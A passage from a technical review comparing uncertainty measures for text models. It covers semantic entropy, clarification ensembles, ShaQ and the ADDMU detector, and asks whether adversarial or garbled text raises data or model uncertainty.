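Xiao and Wang (2019) applied the method to text in *Quantifying Uncertainties in Natural Language Processing Tasks*. For classification, they used the average variance of the logits, which they acknowledge doesn't directly measure uncertainty about the output. Learned noise raised the F1 of a model that finds names in news articles from 77.5% to 79.6%, and lowered the perplexity of a small language model from 82.7 to 80.5. Used alone, it worsened predictions of star ratings in Yelp reviews, raising the mean squared error from 0.71 to 0.84 on the 2013 reviews.

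Better predictions would not show that the noise measures data uncertainty. Xiao and Wang's examples are more informative. One of the ten Yelp reviews with the highest noise scores reads, in full, "should game automatic doors!" Another describes a visit to a tyre shop at length but contains little of the writer's opinion. Both scored around 0.80, while reviews full of praise, such as one for a "great sports bar", scored around 0.52. A person could not guess the number of stars from the garbled review, so its high score is right. Xiao and Wang do not report what happens when a clear review contains a typo.

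They also compared the scores with the labels in the news articles. In the training data, "Hong" has four tags, because it can begin the name of a place, a person, an organisation or something else, while "defended" has only one. Words with higher tag entropy received higher data uncertainty on average. This is encouraging, but tag entropy is calculated across many sentences, so it does not measure whether annotators disagree about a word in a particular sentence. In a sentence about Hong Kong, for example, readers would know that "Hong" was not a person.

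The method's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is less clear. When Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate distances in one set of photographs and tested it on another, the average predicted noise hardly changed, from 0.485 to 0.461. They conclude that data uncertainty does not increase for unfamiliar inputs. But in their classification task, a network trained on street scenes gave an average entropy of 0.111 on new street scenes and 0.264 on indoor scenes. Two-label sentiment analysis is closer to the classification task, so learned noise might well rise for text that is merely unfamiliar.

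### Averaging over several models

Expected entropy needs no change to the network's output. For numerical outputs such as star ratings, the variance splits in much the same way. Xiao and Wang combined learned noise with dropout, running each review through the network $M$ times:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \sigma_j^2}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mu_j^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mu_j\Big)^2}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

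If three runs predict 2, 3 and 4 stars, each with a variance of 1, the data uncertainty is the average variance, 1, and the model uncertainty is the variance of the three predictions, 2/3. On the 2013 Yelp reviews, dropout cut the mean squared error from 0.71 to 0.57, both with and without learned noise. Most of that reduction comes from averaging several runs.

Data uncertainty in text classification is often measured from a single run of the classifier. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that model uncertainty is small for texts similar to the training data, so total uncertainty on those texts roughly equals data uncertainty. They therefore measured data uncertainty as the entropy of one model's prediction, or as one minus its highest probability. For model uncertainty, they used density-based scores, including the Mahalanobis distance from the training data.

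They tested how well each of these scores identified the texts that BERT and ELECTRA classifiers got wrong on eight datasets, five of them about toxic or hateful language. The probability-based score and Mahalanobis distance each did better in eight of the 16 pairings of model and dataset. A hybrid beat both in 12, though sometimes by very little. It uses the probability-based score for texts close to the training data and a weighted mixture of both scores for texts further away.

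This suggests that the two scores detect different mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the probability-based score measures data uncertainty, because a classifier can mislabel a clear text. A direct check would compare the scores with disagreement among many annotators.

The main weakness of every entropy-based score is that it can be as high for garbled or off-topic text as for ambiguous text. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained only on restaurant reviews that receives the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry". An overconfident classifier might label it positive with a probability of 0.99. A better classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, but it would do the same for a review that calls a restaurant bad and its food acceptable for the price.

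Their remedy is to have the network predict amounts of evidence instead of probabilities. With evidence $r_1$ and $r_2$ for two labels, let $\alpha_i = r_i + 1$ and $S = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. The predicted probabilities are $\alpha_i / S$, and for two labels their two measures of uncertainty reduce to

$$\text{lack of evidence} = \frac{2}{S}, \qquad \text{conflict} = \frac{2\min(r_1, r_2)}{S}.$$

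The table applies these formulas to their invented values.

| Sentence | $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ | Entropy | Lack of evidence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh review | 1, 99 | 0.056 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mixed review | 50, 50 | 0.693 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Sentence about deep learning | 1, 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0 |

Conflict matches data uncertainty more closely, and it is zero for the sentence about deep learning. But a network cannot learn to measure a lack of evidence from ordinary training data alone, so Hu and Khan also trained theirs on texts from other datasets and on artificially shifted sentence vectors. Adding sentences made of random words did not improve the results. The score of a garbled sentence would depend on which outliers the network was trained on, a weakness it shares with the degree of anomaly.

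### The spread of an embedding

A probabilistic embedding represents a text as a region of the vector space instead of a point. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, use this in a task where the system must either assign a text to a known class or reject it as unknown. BERT and a small additional network turn the text $x$ into a direction $\mu(x)$ and a concentration $\kappa(x)$, which define a distribution over directions $z$:

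$$p(z \mid x) = C_d(\kappa(x))\, \exp\!\big(\kappa(x)\, \mu(x)^{\top} z\big),$$

where $C_d$ makes the total probability equal to 1. A high concentration means that nearly all the probability lies close to $\mu(x)$. A low one means that it is spread widely, which Erlygin and Zaytsev interpret as a sign of ambiguous or noisy text.

Erlygin and Zaytsev scored each measure by how well it picked out the system's mistakes, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. They set the system to wrongly accept 10% of the texts from unknown classes. The spread alone scored 0.52 on requests to a digital assistant, but only 0.17 on questions from Yahoo Answers and −0.04 on news articles. Combining it with information about the positions of the classes raised these scores to 0.73, 0.79 and 0.52. The combined score had an advantage, though, because they trained the network that combines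 the two parts to predict mistakes.

A request that falls between "order a taxi" and "check the traffic" is ambiguous because it could belong to either class. Information about classes matters because, in this method, that ambiguity shows up in the text's position between the two classes, not necessarily in the spread of its embedding. The network learns to give a wide spread to texts that lie far from the centre of their own class.

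That makes the spread a poor way to test Wang and colleagues' suggestion. The network could place a clear sentence full of typos far from its class and give it a wide spread, even though people would agree on its label. Anomaly and measured data uncertainty would then rise together because of how the network was trained.

### The meanings of sampled answers

A large language model that answers questions has no fixed list of labels, and two differently worded answers may mean the same. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups:

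$$SE(x) = -\sum_{g} p(g \mid x) \ln p(g \mid x),$$

where $p(g \mid x)$ is the share of answers in group $g$. It assumes that the grouping is correct and that repeated sampling shows what the model finds plausible.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, point out that semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. One of their examples is the question "Who is the president of this country?" If half of a model's answers name the American president and half the French one, the semantic entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. The score would be the same if the model were asked who was mayor of a small town in 1911 and its answers were split evenly between two names, even though that question is clear.

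To tell the two cases apart, Hou and colleagues have a language model write clarifications of the question, such as "This country refers to the US." They add each clarification $c$ to the question, collect new answers and split the uncertainty of the pooled answers:

$$H[Y \mid x] = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid x)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\, H[Y \mid x, c]}_{\text{what remains}}.$$

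This is the same identity as the one for several models, except that the model stays fixed and the clarifications vary. Mutual information therefore measures disagreement between clarifications instead of between models, so it represents data uncertainty.

The table works through three invented cases. For the president, the clarifications are "the US" and "France", both equally likely.

| Question | Answers without clarification | Semantic entropy | Ambiguity | What remains |
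|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | half American, half French | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mayor in 1911 | half one name, half another | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| President | all American | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, either clarification settles the answer, so all the uncertainty comes from the question. In the second, there is nothing to clarify, and the model's uncertainty remains just as high. In the last row, the model always answers as if the user were American. Its semantic entropy is zero even though the question is as ambiguous as before, and this ambiguity shows only when the question is clarified.

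The remaining term can include data uncertainty as well as model uncertainty. For example, a model asked how a fair coin will land should stay at 50/50 after any clarification, and that uncertainty comes from the data. Hou and colleagues therefore claim to isolate only the data uncertainty caused by ambiguous input.

The clarifications of a question with a typo should all describe the same intended question, giving a score near zero, while those of a question too garbled to recover should describe several different questions, giving a high score. Both results would be correct in principle, but they depend on the model that writes the clarifications, which could produce a single confident but wrong reading of a garbled question.

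### Tests on ambiguous questions

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people marked the questions that had more than one right answer. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.549 for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. This is not clearly better than guessing, because the standard error is about 0.04 if about half the questions were ambiguous. The clarification method had an AUC of 0.717.

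They also tried expected entropy. Since they couldn't train several versions of GPT-3.5, they prompted it with five different sets of examples and treated the results as five models. The average data uncertainty was 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions, and the AUC was 0.536. Changing the examples is at best a rough substitute for training several models, so these results are stronger evidence against the substitute than against expected entropy.

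When Hou and colleagues replaced the generated clarifications with the dataset's human-written ones, the AUC rose to 0.898, so the hard part seems to be finding the ambiguity. On a second dataset, whose instructions contained deliberately obvious ambiguities, generated clarifications gave an AUC of 0.813, against 0.660 for semantic entropy.

In 2026, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added a method of their own, ShaQ. It first finds the ambiguous phrases in the input, then generates readings of each and collects answers for every combination of readings. A phrase's share of the ambiguity is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a joint result fairly among the players. For two phrases, the share of the first is

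$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\, I(Y; C_1 \mid x) + I(Y; C_1 \mid x, C_2) \,\big],$$

the average of what its clarification tells us before and after we clarify the other phrase.

One of their examples is "The man in the suit walked into the bank", followed by the question of whether he went to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a building or a riverside. Suppose that all four combinations are equally likely and that the answer is "yes" only for a customer in a building. The total uncertainty is then 0.562 nats. Learning who the man is removes an average of 0.216 nats if we don't yet know what kind of bank it is, and 0.347 if we do. The man's share of the uncertainty is the mean of these two figures, 0.281. By symmetry the bank has the same share, so the two shares add up to 0.562. If we counted only the uncertainty each phrase removes once the other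 is clear, the sum would be 0.693, which is more than the total uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues used AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. AmbiEnt is a set of ambiguous and clear sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The table shows the AUC of each measure for detecting ambiguity in their tests and in the earlier one.

| Measure | AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 (Hou and colleagues) | AmbigQA, GPT-4 (Lee and colleagues) | AmbiEnt, GPT-5.4 mini (Lee and colleagues) |
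|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.572 | 0.576 |
| Ensemble of prompts | 0.536 | 0.603 | 0.590 |
| Clarification ensemble | 0.717 | 0.607 | 0.554 |
| ShaQ | – | 0.658 | 0.777 |

The clarification ensemble's advantage almost disappeared in the retest, and on AmbiEnt it did slightly worse than semantic entropy. ShaQ did much better on AmbiEnt, with AUCs of 0.720 and 0.765 using two Gemini models, while the clarification ensemble was close to chance. ShaQ's lead on AmbigQA is less secure, because the clarification ensemble scored slightly higher (0.646 against 0.636) when GPT-5.4 mini answered the questions instead of GPT-4.

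In theory, the total data uncertainty that ShaQ divides among the phrases is the same quantity that the clarification ensemble estimates. Yet ShaQ is a fairly good detector on AmbiEnt, where the clarification ensemble is near random. ShaQ's advantage must therefore come from finding better clarifications or from estimating the entropies more consistently. Because the estimates can differ this much, a study of adversarial text that used only one of the methods could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

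### Rewording the question

Other methods change the wording of an input and observe how much the output changes. Examples are the masking-based uncertainty that ADDMU uses to detect attacks and the measure that *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces for large language models. The idea is that a model should give the same answer to questions with the same meaning.

Inv-Entropy starts with the original question and, in the main experiments, nine paraphrases. Let $a(x_i, x_j)$ be the similarity of two versions of the question. Dividing each similarity by the sum of its row gives a matrix

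$$P_x[i,j] = \frac{a(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_k a(x_i, x_k)},$$

and the same calculation on the answers gives $P_y$. The score is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = (P_y P_x)[i,i].$$

The entry $p_i$ is the probability that a walk returns to question $i$ after starting from its answer, stepping to a similar answer, and then stepping from that answer's question to a similar question. If the answers are all unrelated, the first step stays at the same answer, so the walk is more likely to end where it began, and with ten versions this raises the score.

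For instance, if each of ten versions has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to each of the others, the score is 2.30 when all ten answers are the same and 3.10 when they are completely unrelated. If the similarity between versions is 0.9 instead, the score for unrelated answers falls to 2.43. If the similarity measure rates all ten versions as identical in meaning, the score is 2.30 whatever the model answers. Inv-Entropy therefore works only if the paraphrases differ somewhat in meaning, or if the similarity measure wrongly rates them as different.

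The method predicted quite well which of GPT-3.5's answers were wrong. Its AUC was 0.788 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.780 on MMLU's exam questions, compared with 0.579 and 0.518 for semantic entropy. But wrong answers more often result from missing knowledge than from ambiguous questions, so these results are weak evidence that it measures data uncertainty.

Song and colleagues sample several answers to each version of a question. They describe the paraphrases as capturing model uncertainty and the repeated samples as capturing data uncertainty from the randomness of sampling. Data uncertainty in this sense is different from the ambiguity of the question. Raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how freely it picks less likely words, makes its answers more random but doesn't make the question more ambiguous. Song and colleagues count it in a measure's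 favour if its score rises with the temperature.

A typo would probably have little effect on Inv-Entropy if the model that writes the paraphrases could still interpret the question, because it would correct the typo. If the question were too garbled to correct, the paraphrases might differ in meaning and produce different answers. The score would then rise, but it could rise just as much for a clear question that receives inconsistent answers.

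### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask a language model whether a sentence is ambiguous. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this with four models of around 7 billion parameters, using eight prompts. They tested variants of sentences like the one about the telescope, about half of which are ambiguous, and average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%. The best of the four, Gemma, answered "yes" almost every time. These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may do better.

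The models' internal representations were more informative. Simple classifiers trained on them separated ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with at least 90% accuracy, depending on the layer and the word. But this test used only 142 variants of the telescope sentence. A classifier could do well by learning that "binoculars" goes with one label and "book" with the other, so the result doesn't show that it would detect ambiguity in a new sentence.

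*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 paper, reports that even an imperfect signal of ambiguity, used alongside a measure of total uncertainty, helps to predict a model's errors, because uncertainty scores mix data uncertainty with model uncertainty. The method needs training examples labelled for ambiguity, so using it on adversarial text would first require collecting such examples.

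## The case that anomaly appears as data uncertainty

People work out the label of a review from its words. If an attack garbles or replaces some of those words, less evidence may remain, and a good predictor should predict the label with less confidence. This is data uncertainty, which more training data would not remove, because the evidence is missing from the review. If the same damage also makes the review look strange, anomaly and data uncertainty should tend to rise together.

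*Test-Time Modification* (2025) applies the same reasoning to photographs, where darkness, noise and bad weather are sources of aleatoric uncertainty.

Information theory supports the argument up to a point. Let $X$ be the original text, $X'$ the altered one and $Y$ the label. If the edits depend only on the original text and not on the label, then

$$H(Y \mid X') \geq H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the text. Suppose that a single word settles the label of every review, and that noise deletes this word from 30% of them. If readers of the damaged reviews must guess between two equally likely labels, the average uncertainty rises from 0 to $0.3 \times 0.693 \approx 0.208$ nats.

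But the two sides can also be equal, as with the typo "blsend", which readers can easily undo.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, give an example that contradicts the argument in both directions. They used an earlier version of their detector to score a review that praises a film for having "so closely matched the spirit of a man and his work". The original's degree of anomaly was 0.3%. A version with the misspellings "moviMe" and "sptrit" scored 99.2%, although the praise is as clear as before. A paraphrase, "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", scored 0.4%, although it no longer indicates whether the film is good. One example proves little, but it shows that the argument covers only edits that destroy evidence, and that such edits need not look odd.

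### How ADDMU scores a sentence

ADDMU, a detector Yin and colleagues built to catch both ordinary and far-boundary adversarial examples, is the main attempt to put the argument into practice. They start from the idea that adversarial sentences lie off the manifold of the training data, so a model's uncertainty about them should be high even when it gives its answer a high probability. They measure this uncertainty by varying first the input and then the model.

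Their masking-based uncertainty, which they call data uncertainty (DU), keeps the model fixed. Let $y$ be the label that the model predicts for the sentence $x$. The method makes $N_d$ copies $x_1, \dots, x_{N_d}$, each with a random selection of words masked, and averages the doubt about that same label:

$$\mathrm{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\big(1 - p_y(x_i)\big).$$

If the predicted label's probabilities on five masked copies of an ordinary review are 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.96, the score is 0.04. If the probabilities on the copies of an altered review are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.38, even if the model was 95% confident before masking.

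Their model uncertainty (MU) leaves dropout on and runs the sentence through the model $N_m$ times. With $C$ labels, let $p_{cj}$ be the probability of label $c$ in run $j$, and $\bar p_c$ its average over the runs. The score is the variance of these probabilities, averaged over the labels:

$$\mathrm{MU}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{j=1}^{N_m}\big(p_{cj} - \bar p_c\big)^2.$$

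With two labels and three runs that give one of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the score is about 0.027.

For BERT, Yin and colleagues used ten dropout runs. They made 100 masked copies on the three datasets of single texts, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the words masked. They made 25 copies on SNLI's sentence pairs, all with 10% of the words masked.

The two scores have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of clean texts that score at least as high. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 clean training texts have a masking-based uncertainty at least as high as the new sentence's, and 100 have a dropout variance at least as high. The p-values are then $q_d = 0.04$ and $q_m = 0.10$. ADDMU multiplies them to get 0.004, and treats a smaller product as more suspicious.

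This product is not itself a p-value, since multiplying two numbers below 1 often gives a small result even for clean text. Fisher's method makes the correction. If the two p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 for clean texts, the chance that their product is $k$ or less is

$$k\,(1 - \ln k) = 0.004 \times (1 + 5.52) \approx 0.026.$$

The two p-values are probably not independent. A sentence close to the decision boundary will probably score high on both measures. With BERT, the measures also share a step, because Yin and colleagues found it helpful to average the dropout variance over ten masked copies of the sentence. In the extreme case where the two p-values are always equal, a product of 0.004 or less would occur in $\sqrt{0.004} \approx 6.3\%$ of clean texts, compared with 2.6% if they were independent.

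An alarm threshold taken from the formula would therefore produce more false alarms than expected. This doesn't affect the detection results, because ranking the texts requires only the product, and Yin and colleagues set their threshold by the false-alarm rate instead.

### What ADDMU detects

Yin and colleagues tested ADDMU with BERT as the victim model, on the same 16 attack-dataset pairs as the older detectors. Each test had equal numbers of benign and adversarial texts, made from different originals. On SST-2, ADDMU detected TextFooler's ordinary examples with an AUC of 0.888 and its far-boundary examples with an AUC of 0.880 (0.873 in the paper's detailed breakdown). The victim model's confidence detected the ordinary examples almost as well, with an AUC of 0.880, but its AUC fell to 0.819 on the far-boundary ones.

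The breakdown also includes results for each half of ADDMU alone. The table's first four columns show the AUC for ordinary TextFooler examples, and the last two show averages over all 16 pairings.

| Score | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI | All ordinary | All far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.880 | 0.975 | 0.906 | 0.836 | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| Masking-based uncertainty | 0.878 | 0.983 | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.890 | 0.860 |
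| Dropout variance | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.901 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| ADDMU (both) | 0.888 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.889 |

At the threshold that flags 10% of benign texts, ADDMU caught an average of 73.5% of ordinary adversarial examples and 65.8% of far-boundary ones, about 7 and 19 points more than confidence alone.

On ordinary TextFooler examples, the masking-based score did no better than plain confidence on SST-2 and Yelp. Its advantage over confidence is clearer on far-boundary examples, but its average AUC fell by 0.030 there, compared with only 0.003 for dropout variance. Most of the difference between the masking-based score and dropout variance on far-boundary examples comes from SNLI. Without SNLI, dropout variance averages 0.900 and the masking-based score averages 0.893.

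Yin and colleagues suggest that SNLI needs a more sophisticated way of making copies. This may be partly because its texts are short. By their count, SNLI texts average 8.3 words, and if each word of an eight-word text has a 10% chance of being masked, about 43% of copies will have no masked words. The score then depends heavily on the model's ordinary confidence, which also does badly on SNLI.

The shared masking step could have inflated the results for dropout variance. But when Yin and colleagues calculated dropout variance without masking for RoBERTa, it still had the higher average AUC on far-boundary examples from SST-2 and AG News (0.896 against 0.876).

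The ADDMU paper describes the method as unsupervised because no part of it trains on adversarial text. But the numbers of copies and runs, the mask rates and the dropout rate were chosen by trying them on 100 attacked texts per dataset. This gives ADDMU some advantage over the density method, which used the settings from its original paper, though the advantage is probably modest because there were few settings to choose from.

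The results of a separate experiment fit the names of the two scores fairly well. If dropout variance measures what the model has yet to learn, and masking-based uncertainty measures noise in the text, the model should learn most from adversarial sentences that score high on the first and low on the second. Yin and colleagues split 11,199 TextFooler sentences from SST-2 into four groups, added one group at a time to BERT's training data, and attacked the retrained model.

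| Adversarial sentences added | Number | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.3% |
| Low masking-based uncertainty, low dropout variance | 2,800 | 90.6% |
| High masking-based uncertainty, low dropout variance | 2,800 | 88.6% |
| High masking-based uncertainty, high dropout variance | 2,799 | 87.1% |
| Low masking-based uncertainty, high dropout variance | 2,799 | 85.1% |
| All | 11,199 | 87.4% |

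The predicted group did best, and did so again with far-boundary examples. Its lead over the next group is only two points, which could be chance on a test set of about 800 sentences. Among sentences with low dropout variance, those with high masking-based uncertainty were more useful, which would be unexpected if that score measured noise.

### What masking measures

The main objection to ADDMU's terminology is that masking tests how stable one fixed model is around an input. Replacing BERT with another classifier changes a sentence's masking-based score but not its data uncertainty.

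The formula makes the problem more specific. The mean of $1 - p_y(x_i)$ is just 1 minus the average probability of the predicted label, so it depends only on the average prediction, which, as with several models, hides whether the copies were unsure or disagreed. Here are two invented sentences with two possible labels and ten masked copies each (entropies in nats):

| Probability of the predicted label | DU | Average entropy of the copies | Disagreement between copies |
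|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in all ten copies | 0.4 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 1 in six copies, 0 in four | 0.4 | 0 | 0.673 |

The score is the same in both rows. It behaves like a measure of total uncertainty under the definitions used for expected entropy and mutual information.

Image researchers have had a similar dispute about test-time augmentation, which runs a model on several flipped, rotated or noisy versions of an image and compares the results. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (Wang, Li et al., 2018) presents the spread of these results as data uncertainty. Another group later claimed that the spread captures model uncertainty. According to *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth et al., 2024), neither side had tested its claim.

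Kahl and colleagues tested uncertainty scores for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. To test for data uncertainty, they used images that different people, or simulated raters, had outlined differently, and checked whether a score was high where the outlines disagreed. To test for model uncertainty, they trained on one kind of image, such as scenes from a video game, and checked whether a score was higher on another, such as real street scenes. Test-time augmentation, which measures how much predictions differ across altered versions of an image, behaved much like disagreement between separately trained models, and often detected unfamiliar images better than dropout did. Kahl and colleagues conclude that it is best suited to measuring model uncertainty.

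This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that varying the input measures data uncertainty, but it doesn't transfer directly to ADDMU, which masks words rather than flipping images. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) describes augmentation as a test of stability under changes that should not alter the answer. A blood vessel is still a vessel when the image is flipped, so if the answer changes, the model must be wrong. Masking a word can change what the answer should be, as it does when the masked word is the "not" in "not good".

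*Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) uses the same masking on text, but to simulate epistemic uncertainty. It also misspells and replaces words, on the grounds that the models had not seen such noise in training. It tests five models, including BERT and GPT-2, on sentiment and hate speech. Masking generally raised both predictive entropy and a dropout-based measure the most, while synonyms had little effect. The study did not measure data uncertainty.

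The opening argument describes how sure a good predictor should be, but in their results real models often fell short of that standard. Uncertainty generally rose more slowly than accuracy fell. When letters were replaced with similar-looking digits and symbols, BERT's accuracy dropped steeply with little or no rise in either measure of uncertainty. Inputs can therefore be very anomalous and lead to many errors without making the model noticeably less sure.

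The most direct evidence for the objection comes from repairing adversarial texts. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, masked 40% of the words, the highest rate that ADDMU uses, in 1,000 AG News articles. A small convolutional network still classified over 90% of the benign articles correctly. On TextFooler's versions of the same articles, masking restored the right label for about half. These attacks were fragile combinations of edits, and the network could often classify the articles correctly with even fewer words.

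Random synonyms worked better than masks. Wang, Xiong and He made 25 versions of each text by replacing many of its words with random synonyms, then combined the model's outputs. This raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews under TextFooler attack from 9.5% to 89.1%, close to its 91.9% on unaltered reviews.

One example is a news item about a security flaw in tabbed web browsers. After TextFooler changed "Browsing Flaws" to "searches mistakes" and made several similar edits, the network classified the item as world news with 54.2% confidence. The random synonyms made the text even clumsier, and one version included the phrase "blue users at risk". Yet the combined prediction across these versions was science and technology, with 93.6% confidence. TextFooler's version still mentions browsers, a security weakness and spoofing attacks, so a reader would have little doubt about the topic.

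No processing of a text can add evidence about its label. If random synonyms let the same model recover the right label, the evidence must have survived the attack. (The same point counts against the claim in *Test-Time Modification* that cleaning up a damaged image reduces its aleatoric uncertainty. If the cleaned image makes the answer clear, a better predictor could have found it in the damaged one.)

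A high masking-based score can therefore mean that the text still contains evidence for the correct label, which is the opposite of what the argument supposes. When masks cover the words that the attacker planted, the remaining evidence lowers the probability of the wrong label, and the score rises.

### Lost evidence as instability

The best reply is that lost evidence also appears as instability, so a measure of instability will respond to data uncertainty, even if not only to that.

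Wang, Li and colleagues give this idea a formal basis. They treat the observed image as one noisy, transformed version of a hidden original, and ask what the model would predict for each original that could have produced it. For a text $x$ with possible originals $x_0$, the same idea gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{x_0} p(x_0 \mid x)\, p(y \mid x_0),$$

provided that the label depends only on the original. Suppose that a damaged review calls the acting "aw", followed by a smudge. If "awful" and "awesome" are equally likely, the label has an entropy of 0.693 nats, even though a classifier would be certain about either original. This is real data uncertainty, and it appears entirely as disagreement between the possible originals.

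Kahl and colleagues read disagreement between versions of an input as model uncertainty. That doesn't conflict with reading it as data uncertainty here, because flipped copies of an image all have the same right answer, while the possible originals of a damaged text may have different ones, as may the clarifications of an ambiguous question. For "blsend", nearly all the probability would go to "blend", and the data uncertainty would correctly stay the same.

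However, ADDMU's masked copies are not possible versions of the original text. Masking "blsend" hides the typo without restoring "blend", and the other masks remove undamaged words. A method closer to the formula would use a language model to propose likely originals and would weight each by its probability.

The reply can still hold indirectly. Suppose a classifier keeps its prediction as long as at least one supporting word survives. With 30% of the words masked at random, a review with four supporting words loses all of them in only $0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$ of the copies. If an attack destroys three of the four, the remaining one is masked in 30% of the copies, so the prediction is less stable because fewer words support it.

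Masking-based uncertainty probably overstates the data uncertainty of short texts, because a label can be clear even when it depends on one word. Readers would not doubt that "Loved it" is positive, but masking "Loved" removes the evidence for that label and makes the text look uncertain.

ADDMU's score also ranks sentences wrongly by label uncertainty when the model predicts a different label for the masked copies. Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives a sentence's original predicted label an average probability of 0.5 across its masked copies. The score is 0.5, and the average prediction has the maximum entropy of 0.693 nats. If the average probability for a second sentence is only 0.1, the score rises to 0.9, but the entropy falls to 0.325 nats because the model now fairly clearly favors the other label. ADDMU treats the second sentence as more suspicious, which makes sense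 for catching attacks, since the original prediction was probably wrong, but reverses the order of the two sentences by label uncertainty.

The suggested link depends heavily on which of these cases is more common. The repair results on IMDB suggest that the evidence survives. So do the judgments of Yin and colleagues' crowd workers, who mostly kept the original labels of the TextFooler sentences that ADDMU detected on SST-2. ADDMU's detection results are good evidence that adversarial sentences make predictions unstable, but weak evidence that they have high data uncertainty.

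### Matching sensitivity with entropy

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* turns the connection between instability and doubt into a requirement that the two should match. The paper measures sensitivity as the average divergence $D$ between the model's output for an input $x$ and its outputs for slightly changed versions $x'$ that keep the meaning. From this it subtracts the predictive entropy, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$:

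$$\mathrm{SUA}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\big] - \lambda H(Y \mid x).$$

A positive score means that the model is unstable but its entropy is too low to reflect this. In one of the paper's examples, a small change to the question "What is the capital of France?" gives a sensitivity of 0.34, while the entropy is 0.02. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is 0.32. After training to reduce such scores, the sensitivity falls to 0.11 and the entropy rises to 0.14, so the score is −0.03.

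Part of that improvement goes beyond what data uncertainty warrants. The question is as clear as before, so the model should have become more stable without becoming less confident. Raising the entropy of its predictions on a clear question makes its uncertainty match its own weakness.

The paper reports that its method predicted a model's errors on question answering with an AUC of 0.741, compared with 0.658 for checking whether repeated answers agree. It also reports gains on sentence pairs and topic classification. But it doesn't name the models or datasets, so the results can't be checked and are hard to give much weight.

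The proof of its main theorem also has a gap. The theorem is supposed to give an upper limit on a model's error under the worst small change to an input, but the proof replaces the largest possible change in the output with the average change. If one of ten rewordings changes the output by 0.9 and the others don't change it, the average change is only 0.09. Putting a smaller number into an upper limit can make the limit false. A later step also reverses an inequality, so the proof would need more than a small repair.

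The score can also miss ambiguous inputs, which the paper also covers. A model that always takes "this country" to mean the United States may give the same answer to every rewording of a question. The paper lists such cases among the method's failures, with low sensitivity and low entropy. Their score is therefore close to zero, and the method would need a separate measure of ambiguity to detect them.

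## The case that anomaly is model uncertainty

The standard objection to Wang and colleagues' suggestion is that anomaly is linked to model uncertainty rather than data uncertainty. A classifier has had no chance to learn how to label a sentence unlike anything in its training data. Its uncertainty about that sentence is model uncertainty, because labelled examples of similar sentences would reduce it. Data uncertainty arises with sentences like "Not what I expected", which may appear in the training data hundreds of times with both labels. On this view, a sentence can be anomalous or ambiguous without being both.

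Smith and Gal hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, where the training data do little to constrain a model's predictions. Plausible models should disagree there, so mutual information should be high. Predictive entropy should be high there too, but it should also be high for a natural image that could be either a 1 or a 7. A detector based on entropy would then wrongly flag ambiguous natural images as adversarial.

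### Two ways to blend two digits

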